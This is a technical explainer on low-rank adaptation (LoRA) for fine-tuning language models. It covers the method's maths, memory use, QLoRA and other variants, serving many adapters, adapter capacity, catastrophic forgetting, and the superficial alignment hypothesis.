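B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed scaling number. The rank r is usually far smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer computes Wx + γB(Ax). Multiplying by A compresses x to r numbers, and multiplying by B expands them to the width of the normal output. This resembles a bottleneck adapter, but LoRA runs alongside the frozen matrix W and has no non-linear function between A and B.

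As a two-by-two example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let r and γ both be 1. A is then a single row that starts at random values, say (2, 1), and B is a single column that starts at (0, 0). For the input x = (1, 1), the frozen matrix gives (3, 7), and the adapter adds nothing because B is zero.

Now suppose the right output would have been (4.5, 4), and the loss is half the squared distance from it.

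1. The error is (3, 7) − (4.5, 4) = (−1.5, 3).
2. A turns the input into one number, Ax = 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.
3. The slope of the loss with respect to B is the error times that number, (−4.5, 9).
4. With a learning rate of 1/9, the program moves B against the slope, from (0, 0) to (0.5, −1).
5. BA now has the rows (1, 0.5) and (−2, −1), so W′ has the rows (2, 2.5) and (1, 3).
6. The adapted layer gives W′x = (4.5, 4), as required.

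W is unchanged, though every entry of W′ differs from the matching entry of W. The change is still very restricted. Both rows of BA are multiples of (2, 1), so the adapter's effect depends only on the input's component along that direction. The input (1, −2) has no such component, so W and W′ both give (−3, −5). A rank-1 adapter responds to one direction in the input and shifts the output along one direction, while a rank-16 adapter allows sixteen such pairs of directions.

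LoRA doesn't reduce the number of weights to train in a matrix this small, because A and B together have four, as many as W, but it does in larger matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while A and B at rank 16 have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 between them, or 0.78% as many.

#### The starting values and the scaling factor

B starts at zero so that W′ equals W when training begins. The slope of the loss is γGAᵀ for B and γBᵀG for A, where G is the slope with respect to W′. If A also started at zero, both slopes would be zero and training would never change either matrix. A therefore starts with random values. The first step changes only B, as in the example, and A begins to change on the second.

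The scaling factor is normally γ = α/r, where α is a number the customiser picks. A higher rank adds terms to the sum BA, and dividing by r keeps the total from growing with them. Hu and colleagues used this scaling to avoid finding new training settings for each rank. They treated α as roughly another way of setting the learning rate and didn't tune it. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) found that with the 1/r factor, the best learning rate is about the same at every rank.

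#### Which matrices get an adapter

Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention matrices. They compared several ways of distributing 18 million trained weights in GPT-3, testing each on turning questions into database queries. Accuracy was 70.4% when all the weights went to the query matrices at rank 8, and 73.7% when they were split between the query and value matrices at rank 4. Spreading the adapter over more matrices therefore helped more than raising its rank, and adapting only the query and value matrices became standard practice.

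Later experiments extended this lesson to the MLP. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) tuned a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model and could match full fine-tuning only by attaching LoRA to every weight matrix in the transformer layers, not just the standard ones. Once they did, the rank made no difference. Schulman found that attention-only LoRA does worse even when a higher rank gives it as many trained weights. Since the MLP blocks hold most of a model's weights, an adapter that skips them doesn't directly adjust most of the model's computation.

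#### Merging the adapter into the model

Once training ends, a program can compute W + γBA and store the result in place of W. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed, which is LoRA's main advantage over bottleneck adapters. The program can undo the merge by subtracting γBA, but rounding makes the recovered weights slightly inexact, so it is safer to keep a copy of the original.

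He, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that, contrary to a common belief, LoRA without merging requires extra arithmetic in both training and use. It can still shorten training, because large runs spend much of their time moving data between processors, and LoRA reduces the amount of data they must move. In Hu and colleagues' runs on GPT-3, each processor handled 43.1 tokens a second with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning.

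### Why a low rank might be enough

A 4,096 × 4,096 update could have any rank up to 4,096, so a rank-16 adapter rules out nearly every possible change. The idea that such a restricted adapter can still make useful changes came partly from research on how many numbers fine-tuning needs to adjust.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained a model indirectly. If θ₀ is the list of all D pretrained weights, they set

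θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where z is a list of only d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random rule that converts them into changes to all D weights. They then looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning got 85% of answers right, for example, the target was 76.5%. This smallest d is their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension.

RoBERTa-Large, an improved version of BERT, has about 355 million weights, but training 207 numbers was enough to reach 90% of its full performance at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. A similar task with a hundred times as many training examples needed 774. The smaller, older BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. More pretraining lowered these estimates, and larger models tended to have lower ones. The true figures are probably lower still, because random directions are unlikely to be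 the best ones to train along. But 90% of full performance leaves a noticeable gap, and classifying sentences is much simpler than writing long answers.

Inspired by this result, Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". The hypothesis concerns only the update. The pretrained matrices typically have full rank, and LoRA doesn't compress or simplify them. The hypothesis also doesn't follow directly from the earlier finding, because changing a single number in z moves all the weights at once in a random pattern, which generally has full rank in each matrix. A task could therefore need few trainable numbers and still not suit a low-rank update.

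The better evidence for LoRA comes from training at different ranks. On the database-query task, GPT-3 with adapters on its query and value matrices scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. When Hu and colleagues compared the directions learned at ranks 8 and 64, only the most important ones overlapped strongly. Much of what the adapters learned with the extra rank was therefore probably noise.

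"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" compared a rank-4 update to one query matrix with the matrix itself. The original matrix had an overall magnitude of 61.95, but only 0.32 in the directions the update used, where the update had a magnitude of 6.91. In random directions, the original matrix's magnitude was only 0.02. Training seems to have greatly strengthened something the model already did faintly.

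Hu and colleagues didn't expect a small rank to work for every task. If a task were in a different language from the pretraining text, they thought retraining the whole model could well do better. How LoRA compares with full fine-tuning depends largely on how much information the training data contains.

### How much memory does each method need?

Most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimizer or a close variant, which keeps two running averages for each trained weight: one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) cites the memory needed to store these averages as one of the main reasons for inventing LoRA.

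Full fine-tuning stores each weight in 2 bytes, its current slope in another 2, and the two averages, which need more precision, in 4 bytes each. At 12 bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes 96 gigabytes (GB). A 65-billion-weight model takes 780 GB, in line with the more than 780 GB that Dettmers and colleagues report. Many training programs also keep a 4-byte copy of every weight, which would bring the 8-billion-weight model to 128 GB.

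With LoRA, training stores gradients and the optimizer's running averages only for the adapter. In a model shaped like Llama 3.1 8B, rank-16 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix have about 42 million weights, which take up 0.5 GB at 12 bytes each. The frozen weights still need 16 GB and now make up almost all of the total.

QLoRA, the method of Dettmers and colleagues, shrinks the frozen part by storing each of those weights in 4 bits, or half a byte.

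| Method | Model weights | Adapter weights | Slopes | Adam's averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | none | 16 GB | 64 GB | 96 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16 GB | 0.08 GB | 0.08 GB | 0.34 GB | 16.5 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 4.1 GB | 0.08 GB | 0.08 GB | 0.34 GB | 4.6 GB |

QLoRA stores each weight in four bits, which can distinguish only 16 values. Pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so Dettmers and colleagues spaced the values closely near zero and further apart at the extremes, in a format they call NormalFloat. The program splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block. If that value is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25. The nearest of the 16 values is about 0.246, so the program stores its 4-bit code and later recovers a weight of 0.0197.

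Each block also stores its scaling constant, which at 32 bits adds half a bit per weight. Compressing the constants cuts this to 0.127 bits, saving about 3 GB for a 65-billion-weight model. The program expands each matrix back to 16 bits when it has to multiply by it. The adapter stays at 16 bits, so training can still make fine adjustments to it. Dettmers and colleagues combined these steps with a way of moving Adam's averages to ordinary memory when the GPU runs short of memory, which let them tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48 GB GPU.

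The totals in the table are minimums. The 4-bit version of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA took up about 5 GB in practice, probably because some parts stayed at higher precision. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results used to trace the loss back through the layers. For one short batch on that model, these took 567 megabytes (MB), while the LoRA weights took 26 MB. Recomputing the intermediate results instead of storing them all cut the 567 MB to 18 MB per sequence. Lowering the rank therefore saves little memory, and customisers can put adapters on every matrix without using much more.

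QLoRA is still used to train models on cheap hardware. For example, *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) used it to train a model to describe a protein's function from its sequence.

### Do the newer variants improve on LoRA?

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA. One of the best known is DoRA, which addresses a limit on the kinds of change LoRA tends to learn. A row of weights has a length and a direction, like an arrow. As *Spectral Adapter* (2024) summarises the problem, LoRA tends to change the two in proportion, so it struggles to make a large change in length together with a slight change in direction. *DoRA* (2024) separates them:

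W′ = m ⊙ (W + γBA) / ‖W + γBA‖

The division gives each arrow a length of one, and the trained vector m then sets the lengths. Implementations differ on whether the arrows are rows or columns. The result is a single matrix, so it can replace W after training without making the model larger or slower.

Training with DoRA takes more memory than training with LoRA. *CrossVLA* (2026) compared the two methods at rank 32 on a 7-billion-weight model for controlling robots. DoRA had only slightly more trained weights (34.08 million, compared with 33.55 million for LoRA), but peak memory in the test set-up was 26.17 GB with DoRA and 17.93 GB with LoRA, because this implementation of DoRA built the full adapted matrix at each use.

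Two large comparisons in 2026 have made the gains reported for LoRA variants such as DoRA look doubtful. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed DoRA, suggested that it could become the default replacement for LoRA and reported gains on common-sense reasoning of 3.7 points for Llama 7B and 4.4 for Llama 3 8B. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) retested nine variants on models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights, searching for the best learning rate for each. All came within about one or two percentage points of plain LoRA. DoRA's advantage showed up mainly at low ranks and peaked at 1.1 points on maths at rank 8. The other comparison, by He and colleagues, included more than 3,000 experiments and also found that well-tuned LoRA matches or beats most of its variants.

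Lee and colleagues' results for another variant, PiSSA, show how earlier studies could mislead by comparing methods at a single learning rate. PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest components of W and freezes the rest. On a maths task with a 1-billion-weight Gemma model, PiSSA scored 20.7% at a learning rate of 0.0002, where LoRA scored 17.5%. At about three times that rate, LoRA scored 20.5% and PiSSA fell to 19.1%. A researcher who tested both only at 0.0002 would conclude that PiSSA was clearly better. Of the 64 earlier studies they examined, 46 used a fixed learning rate.

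The same doubt applies to rsLoRA, which replaces the scaling factor α/r with α/√r. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that the usual factor shrinks too fast as the rank rises. With α = 32, going from rank 16 to rank 256 cuts α/r from 2 to 0.125, but cuts α/√r only from 8 to 2. In a test on Llama 2 at ranks from 4 to 2,048, plain LoRA gained almost nothing from higher ranks, while rsLoRA kept improving. However, the test used a single learning rate of 0.00005, less than a tenth of the rate that suited LoRA best in the Gemma example. rsLoRA's larger scaling factor may have partly made up for a learning rate that was too low. *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (2026) uses rsLoRA to tune models that check blockchain programs.

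Other variants are designed to make files smaller or to protect a model's refusals. VeRA freezes A and B at random values shared across the whole model and trains only two scaling vectors per matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that reduces the trained weights from 131,072 to 4,112. New designs are still appearing, such as *ChainDoRA* (2026), which generates DoRA's two matrices from a more compact structure. Most customisers would probably spend their time better trying several learning rates with plain LoRA than trying several variants.

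### Serving many adapters from one model

Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take about 35 TB to store as complete models, but about 354 GB as one shared copy plus a hundred LoRA adapters of 35 MB each. A server can swap adapters between requests or use several customers' adapters at once. Servers gain much of their efficiency by processing many requests in one batch. If the adapters stay separate from W, the server can multiply the whole batch by W in one operation, then add γBAx to each request's result, using the A and B of the customer who sent it. A merged matrix can serve only one customer at a time, so merging suits a model with one heavily used adapter better than a service with many.

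In 2022, Liu and colleagues considered mixed batches harder to run with LoRA than with (IA)³, which only needs to multiply by a different vector for each request. Software has since largely solved this problem. According to Schulman, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, can keep many LoRA adapters in memory and use them in the same batch.

#### Combining several adapters

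Because a LoRA update is just a matrix, a customiser can add several to the same model:

W′ = W + λ₁γ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂γ₂B₂A₂

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each adapter affects the model. An insurer might combine an adapter for its house style with another for its claims vocabulary. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats such mixtures as a separate research area, aimed at handling tasks that no single adapter covers.

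The addition has to use the finished products, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Summing the A matrices and the B matrices separately before multiplying gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains the extra terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ that neither training run produced. Even the correct sum may suit neither purpose where both adapters respond to the same inputs, because each was trained without the other. A customiser who has tested two adapters separately still needs to test the combination, for safety as well as quality.

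#### Why an adapter fits only one version of a model

An adapter stores a correction to particular weights and is of little use without them. In the two-by-two example, the adapter learned to add (1.5, −3) to the output (3, 7) to reach the target (4.5, 4). Suppose the supplier releases a new version in which W has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 2). For the same input, the new matrix gives (4, 4), which is close to the target. The old adapter still adds (1.5, −3), giving (5.5, 1), which is much further from the target than the output without the adapter.

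The mismatch is more fundamental in a real model, because A responds to directions in the residual stream whose role may have changed with further training. If the new version's layers have a different width, the matrices won't fit and the program will report an error. If the widths match, as they usually do for the base and chat versions of one model, the adapter loads normally and the program can't detect the mistake. An old adapter may work tolerably well on a closely related version, but only testing can establish that. Anyone customising a model who wants to keep up with new versions therefore has to save the training data and the exact original weights along with the adapter.

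## Does an adapter learn as much as full fine-tuning, and does it forget less?

LoRA limits the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. That could stop a model from learning everything it otherwise could from its training data, but it could also protect abilities the data doesn't cover. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities forgetting, and usually measure it by testing the model on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning.

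### Code and maths on Llama 2

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on maths, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For each subject, they trained on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, as in pretraining, and separately on questions with answers, which came to 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths. They attached LoRA to every attention and MLP matrix at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

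The study measured learning with GSM8K's word problems and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. It measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and school science. In the table, the target scores are each method's best, and the general scores come from long training runs. LoRA's rank is 256, except for the general score of 50.9, where it is 64.

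| Training data | Target score, full | Target score, LoRA | General score, full | General score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Maths, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Maths, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

On raw code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to do about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion. On instruction data, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at rank 256, but the lower ranks that most people use fell well short on code, scoring 35.8 at rank 16 and 41.7 at rank 64. Maths was easier for LoRA, which scored 62.4 at rank 64. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because maths problems written in English are closer to the pretraining text than code is.

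The title of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* fits its code results better than its maths results. On code, LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning, and at rank 256 on instruction data it also learned just as much. On maths, LoRA forgot nearly as much, and full fine-tuning gave the better overall trade-off between learning and forgetting. On a broad mixture of conversations and tasks, related to the later Tülu 3 data, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at low ranks.

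They also tested Hu and colleagues' hypothesis that fine-tuning makes a low-rank change. They took the change that full fine-tuning had made to each matrix and calculated the rank needed to capture 90% of its variance. This was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and it rose with more training. However, they did this only for raw code, and full fine-tuning may produce a high-rank change even when a low-rank one would be enough. Adding faint random noise to a matrix also produces a high-rank change, so some of the extra rank may do nothing useful.

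### When LoRA keeps up

In 2025, Schulman looked for the conditions under which LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The experiments trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning data at ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate separately each time. They measured loss, which gives smoother results than benchmark scores. With full fine-tuning, loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. High-rank LoRA followed nearly the same line. Lower ranks followed it at first and then learned more slowly, with the slowdown coming earlier at lower ranks.

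LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning if the adapter was large enough for the data, covered all the layers, especially the MLP blocks, and was trained at about ten times the best learning rate for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues had found a similar ratio. Someone who reuses the learning rate from full fine-tuning will probably conclude that LoRA learns badly.

LoRA also does worse than full fine-tuning when batches are large. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap widened as the batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help. Schulman thinks this comes from training a product of two matrices instead of a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the gap may matter little in practice.

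LoRA takes less arithmetic than full fine-tuning when both need the same number of steps. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning does one multiplication in the forward pass and two of the same size in the backward pass, one of which computes the gradients for the weights. LoRA skips that one for the frozen matrix, so a training pass takes slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic. This contradicts He and colleagues' statement that LoRA adds arithmetic during training. However, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning with standard software and a fixed batch size.

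### How much can an adapter hold?

Schulman explains these results by comparing the amount of information in the training data with how much the adapter can store. If a model gives the next token probability p, recording that token takes −log₂ p bits. Language-model datasets usually require about one bit per token, so memorising a million tokens takes about a million bits. Learning the general patterns in them should take fewer. Earlier research estimated that neural networks can store about two bits per weight.

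In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the capacity of adapters directly by training them on sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting them had to come from memory. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits each, for a total of 704 bits. If the trained model could encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter had stored the other 404.

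On a tiny model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained weight, while LoRA stored 3.40 at rank 16 and 2.39 at rank 1. With roughly 37,000 weights, an adapter on the MLP blocks stored 3.06 bits per weight and one on attention stored 2.03, which fits the advice to include the MLP blocks when placing adapters. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight and were still improving when training stopped.

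These figures explain part of the disagreement between the two studies of LoRA and full fine-tuning. Twenty billion tokens of raw code contain something like 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model has roughly 650 million weights, which can store about 1.3 billion bits, so it was bound to fall behind full fine-tuning. Schulman agrees that LoRA does worse on datasets of that size.

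Lack of capacity can't fully explain the gap on instruction data. The code set had 73 million tokens, and a rank-64 adapter, with about 160 million weights, can store about 320 million bits, yet it still scored eight points less than full fine-tuning. The way performance was measured may explain part of the gap, because a small difference in loss can decide whether a program runs. The studies' results also conflict on the scaling number α. At rank 256, Biderman and colleagues found that α = 512 did much better than 32 at every learning rate, while Schulman used 32 throughout and could not improve on it.

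A small gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning may remain even in ordinary use. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes earlier work that repeated each comparison with 10 to 20 random seeds and chose models using data separate from the final test. It reports that LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. For many people customising a model, a much smaller file is worth that gap. *Bits That Count* proposes a way to measure how much useful information a model can compress into its trained weights, and reports that the resulting limits predict when LoRA will underperform.

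### Why reinforcement learning needs so little room

In reinforcement learning, Schulman found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The same counting of bits predicts this. A worked answer of 1,000 tokens gives supervised fine-tuning about 1,000 bits to absorb. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes the 1,000 tokens itself and learns only whether the final answer was right. The update from one answer is

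G = advantage × ∇ log P(answer)

where the advantage is how much better the reward was than the average for that problem. The second factor depends on what the model wrote, and says nothing about what the trainer wants. Only the advantage does, and with right-or-wrong rewards it carries about one bit. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B already has 3 million weights.

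Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how far the adapter could shrink. Their method, TinyLoRA, computes

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the strongest components of the frozen matrix W, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the u numbers in v. Layers can share these numbers, so an adapter for the whole model can consist of a single trained number.

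Reinforcement learning with an adapter of 13 trained numbers (26 bytes at 16 bits each) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, the score was 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same two adapter sizes reached only 83% and 84%. The model was then trained on harder problems, and its scores were averaged over six maths benchmarks.

| Trained numbers | Average score |
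|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had nearly all of the ability. The untrained model scored 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment but 88.2% in the second, which used a different set-up, so part of the first gain could come from learning to present answers in the expected form rather than from better reasoning. Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Llama at every level of performance, perhaps because it had seen similar problems in pretraining. Schulman used Llama for the main maths experiments because of that possibility.

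Tan and colleagues qualified the one-bit argument by training the same small adapter with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each prompt. On three-digit addition, both reached about 94% accuracy or slightly better. The supervised adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the GRPO adapter stored about 57. The GRPO adapter stored some of this information because the model often wrote the right answer, and rewarding that answer reinforced the whole of it.

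They also planted secret codes in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so was almost never rewarded. The limit of one bit therefore applies mainly to answers the model wouldn't produce on its own. Memorisation matters for privacy because a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model could hold about 10 megabytes of its training data, so a company that shares an adapter trained on customers' letters may also be sharing some of the letters.

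### Do equal scores mean equal models?

Two models can do equally well on a task and still differ inside. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared them using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and shifts the output along one direction u, with strength σ. The u directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the v directions. Full fine-tuning mostly changed the strongest directions only slightly. LoRA added strong new directions that resembled none of the originals, which the researchers call intruder dimensions.

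To find intruder directions, they computed the cosine similarity between each of the ten strongest directions in the tuned matrix and every direction in the original. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A direction counts as an intruder if its highest cosine is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. No direction could meet that threshold in two dimensions, because it would always be within 45 degrees of one of two perpendicular axes, which means a cosine of at least 0.7. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction can have a cosine of only 1/64 with every axis.

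Intruders appeared in Llama 2 models tuned with LoRA at ranks up to 256, but disappeared in a maths model at rank 2,048. In a series of runs on RoBERTa, the number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97), but had no clear relation to accuracy on the new task. The correlation with forgetting was weaker in Llama 2, at 0.59.

Intruders and forgetting could be correlated only because longer training produces more of both. To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix and left everything else alone. In a Llama 2 model tuned on maths, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models. They can't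 explain forgetting in general, though, because full fine-tuning produces almost no intruders and often causes more forgetting.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) worked out in *The Intruder Threshold* that an update γBA produces an intruder when its strongest component exceeds a critical strength that depends on the original matrix. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that none becomes that strong. At rank 256, intruders appeared in none of the layers in OLMo 2, 8–17% in Qwen and Llama, and 91% in Mistral.

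The formula predicted the critical strength to within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Giving every layer its adapter's typical value does equally well, but finding that value requires measuring the trained adapter. The formula is more useful for ranking layers by risk, which it does using little more than the original weights. Limiting each layer's update according to its risk reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, with no loss of performance on the new task.

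Intruders may also build up when a customiser trains a model on one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task, and the model lost its earlier abilities faster than it did with full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, with average forgetting of 19.9% for full fine-tuning and 0.6% for LoRA. But LoRA's final accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so it may have had less to forget. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids the problem.

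### Does LoRA forget less, or does it just change the model less?

Lowering the learning rate in full fine-tuning also makes a model change less. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that, in four models with a billion weights each, low rates preserved the original abilities better than high ones. A fair test of LoRA therefore has to compare it with full fine-tuning at many learning rates, including ones too low to give the best score on the new task.

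Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, ran this test on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. They saved models at various points in training and plotted how much each had learned against how much it had forgotten. In the GPT-2 experiments, for every LoRA model there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. The Llama result was similar. Full fine-tuning's advantage depended on using the same optimizer as in pretraining, because models trained with other optimizers forgot more. When they kept only the learning rate that gave the best score on the new task, as Biderman and colleagues had done, they reproduced the earlier result.

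LoRA therefore forgets less in typical settings, but this is doubtful as a general rule. Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-weight test used only maths data, where Biderman and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off. Biderman and colleagues' result favouring LoRA was on code, which Liu and colleagues tested only on the much smaller GPT-2.

*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six adapter methods in twelve settings involving maths, code and image generation, and plain LoRA forgot least in nine. In one of the other three, LoRA forgot most, after the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate for it. PiSSA, a LoRA variant, forgot most in every maths and coding comparison with matched settings.

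### What predicts forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a cause that doesn't depend on the training method. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen chat model on maths, science questions and tool use, sometimes with supervised fine-tuning and sometimes with reinforcement learning. At similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost untouched, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them. The best predictor of the damage was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

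KL = Σ P_old(answer) × log(P_old(answer) / P_new(answer))

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the result is averaged over prompts. Suppose a model answers "What is two plus two?" with "4" 60% of the time, "four" 10% of the time and something wrong 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards either correct form might raise both in proportion, to 83% and 14%, leaving 3% wrong. The divergence would be about 0.46. Supervised fine-tuning on examples where the answer is always "four" might give 94% "four", 3% "4" and the same 3% wrong. The accuracy is the same, but the divergence is about 2.26 because the model now rarely answers "4", which used to be its most common answer.

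In a similar small experiment with images, a network learned to report whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and could do so by naming any digit of the right kind. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how the researchers measured it. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. When the researchers chose training labels in the digit experiment to keep the divergence as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from training on answers the model already tends to give.

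Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the prediction on two 7-to-8-billion-weight models that were learning new facts. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the relationship was often reversed on the other, though each correlation rested on only six models. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. Staying close to the original model on new prompts protects old abilities only if the new prompts resemble the old ones. The change in the model's behaviour on an old task limits how much it can forget that task, but the customiser may have no data to measure that change.

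Reinforcement learning can also damage old abilities. *CFA* (2026) trained Qwen models that take both images and text, without any penalty for moving away from the original model. In the model with 4 billion weights, training on medical images or puzzles lowered the score on the worst-affected benchmark by 25% to 39%. Training the same model on a navigation task did almost no harm, but that task did considerable harm to both a smaller and a larger model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a form of reinforcement learning barely disturbs old behaviour in a simplified model, but the proof assumes that the training target already includes the old behaviour, which ordinary rewards for a new task don't guarantee. Tracking the KL divergence during training takes little compute and can give a customiser a warning, but the customiser still has to test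 each old ability that matters.

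## Does instruction tuning teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Many researchers believe that instruction tuning works much like the 13-number maths adapter, in that the base model already has the knowledge and skills and tuning only gets it to use them in conversation. The evidence for this is good for conversational style but weaker for multi-step reasoning, where more training keeps raising scores. The claim can't be true of facts that were missing from the pretraining text.

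### A thousand good examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Pretraining text includes forum quarrels, adverts and exam papers, but also pages on which a well-informed person answers a question properly. According to the hypothesis, tuning mainly teaches the model to write like those pages, so a small number of examples should be enough.

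To test this, they tuned the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without preference training. They took 750 examples from question-and-answer forums, a how-to site and a creative-writing forum, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an older collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The name LIMA refers to both the model and the dataset.

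Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google Bard's 58% and text-davinci-003's 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model trained from the same LLaMA weights on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

In a separate experiment on a smaller LLaMA model, using up to 16 times as many forum examples didn't make the answers more helpful, according to ChatGPT's grades, but filtering the examples for quality did. The most persuasive result is that adding 30 conversations of several turns to LIMA's original 1,000 examples, which contained none, raised the share of excellent replies in such conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model how conversation works, so it had probably learned most of that in pretraining.

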